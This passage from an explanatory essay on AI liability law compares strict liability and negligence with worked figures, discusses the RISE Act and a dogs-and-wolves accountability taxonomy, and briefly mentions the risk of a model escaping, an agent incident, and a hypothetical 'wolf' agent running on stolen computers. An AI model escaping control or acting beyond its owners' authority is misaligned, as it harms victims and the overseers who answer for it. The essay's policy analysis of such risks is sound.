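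The liability rule can determine whether the developer runs the test at all. If the test is worth $2 million to the developer, then under negligence the developer runs it and gains $1 million on average. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $1 million on average, so it drops the test. Negligence lets a careful company leave the remaining risk with its victims, and that risk adds up to a lot when the company runs many tests.

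Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court would never think to ask about. Suppose the developer could spend $500,000 on training tasks that teach a model to accept failure, and that this would cut the remaining chance of an escape from 2 to 1 per cent. Under strict liability, the developer would save $1 million in expected damages, which is more than the training costs. Under negligence, it would save nothing unless a court already counted such training as part of reasonable care. This is a real advantage of strict liability for AI, because much of what makes a model safe happens in training, where outsiders can see very little.

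The advantage can disappear when the harm is larger than the company. Take a developer worth $10 billion and a 2 per cent chance of a $100 billion disaster. A precaution that costs $150 million would cut the chance to 1 per cent. It would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so any sensible standard of care would require it. But the developer can't lose more than it has:

Strict liability, without the precaution: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million
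Strict liability, with it: $150 million + 1% × $10 billion = $250 million
Negligence, without the precaution: 2% × $10 billion = $200 million
Negligence, with it: $150 million

The developer saves money by skipping the precaution under strict liability, but takes it under negligence because doing so frees it from liability. This is a problem for a model bill that applies strict liability only to catastrophes. An insurer with more money at stake would insist on precautions, but the bill doesn't require developers to carry insurance.

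### The case for limiting liability

The analysis so far counts only the developer's benefits. Suppose the hacking test were also worth $5 million to the public because it revealed flaws that other companies could then repair. The total benefit would be $7 million and the total cost $3 million, but strict liability would still stop the test because the developer would receive only $2 million of the benefit. People who want to limit liability for AI generally have such public benefits in mind, since a useful medical model may help far more people than ever pay its developer. A government could subsidise the work instead of limiting liability, but subsidies cost public money and officials have to decide who deserves them.

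Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the RISE Act, a federal bill unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, in June 2025. The bill would shield a developer from civil suits over errors its AI makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documentation, including what the system is for and where it is known to fail. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

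The reasoning is that the professional is in the best position to prevent the harm. The developer doesn't know the patient, but the doctor does, and the doctor has a duty to check the advice and can choose not to follow it. The bill also gives companies a reason to publish their models' weaknesses, which a simple liability rule may discourage if plaintiffs can use the disclosures in court.

How well this works depends on whether professionals catch the errors, and the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that even trained ones miss some. A patient may also get nothing if a developer carelessly missed a flaw that a careful doctor could not have spotted, because the developer is immune and the doctor did nothing wrong. To overcome that immunity, the patient would have to prove that the developer was reckless or worse, so the case would again depend on a state of mind, this time a human's.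 The bill suits agents even less, because they may act before the professional has anything to check. It would not have protected OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident, because no professional was serving a client.

### When there is nobody to sue

All of these rules depend on a defendant who can pay. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone answers for them, as medieval English law sorted dogs and their wild relatives. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes the four groups. A city's advice chatbot is a Pomeranian, and a system that controls a vehicle is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but has an owner. A freely copied, low-risk model is a fox, which people mostly tolerate, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf.

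Farrar describes the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. It fits the pit bull scenario better, since the agents' owner is known and several plaintiffs have already sued. A real wolf would be an agent that runs on stolen computers and pays its own bills, or a dangerous model that thousands of strangers have copied and altered. The model bill partly deals with the second case by making a developer that releases a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the following five years. After that, or if the developer has gone bankrupt, victims with a valid claim could be unable to collect any money.

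Liability is also weak against governments, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore also require government agencies to demonstrate, before using an AI agent for high-stakes work, that the agent obeys the law even when instructed to break it.
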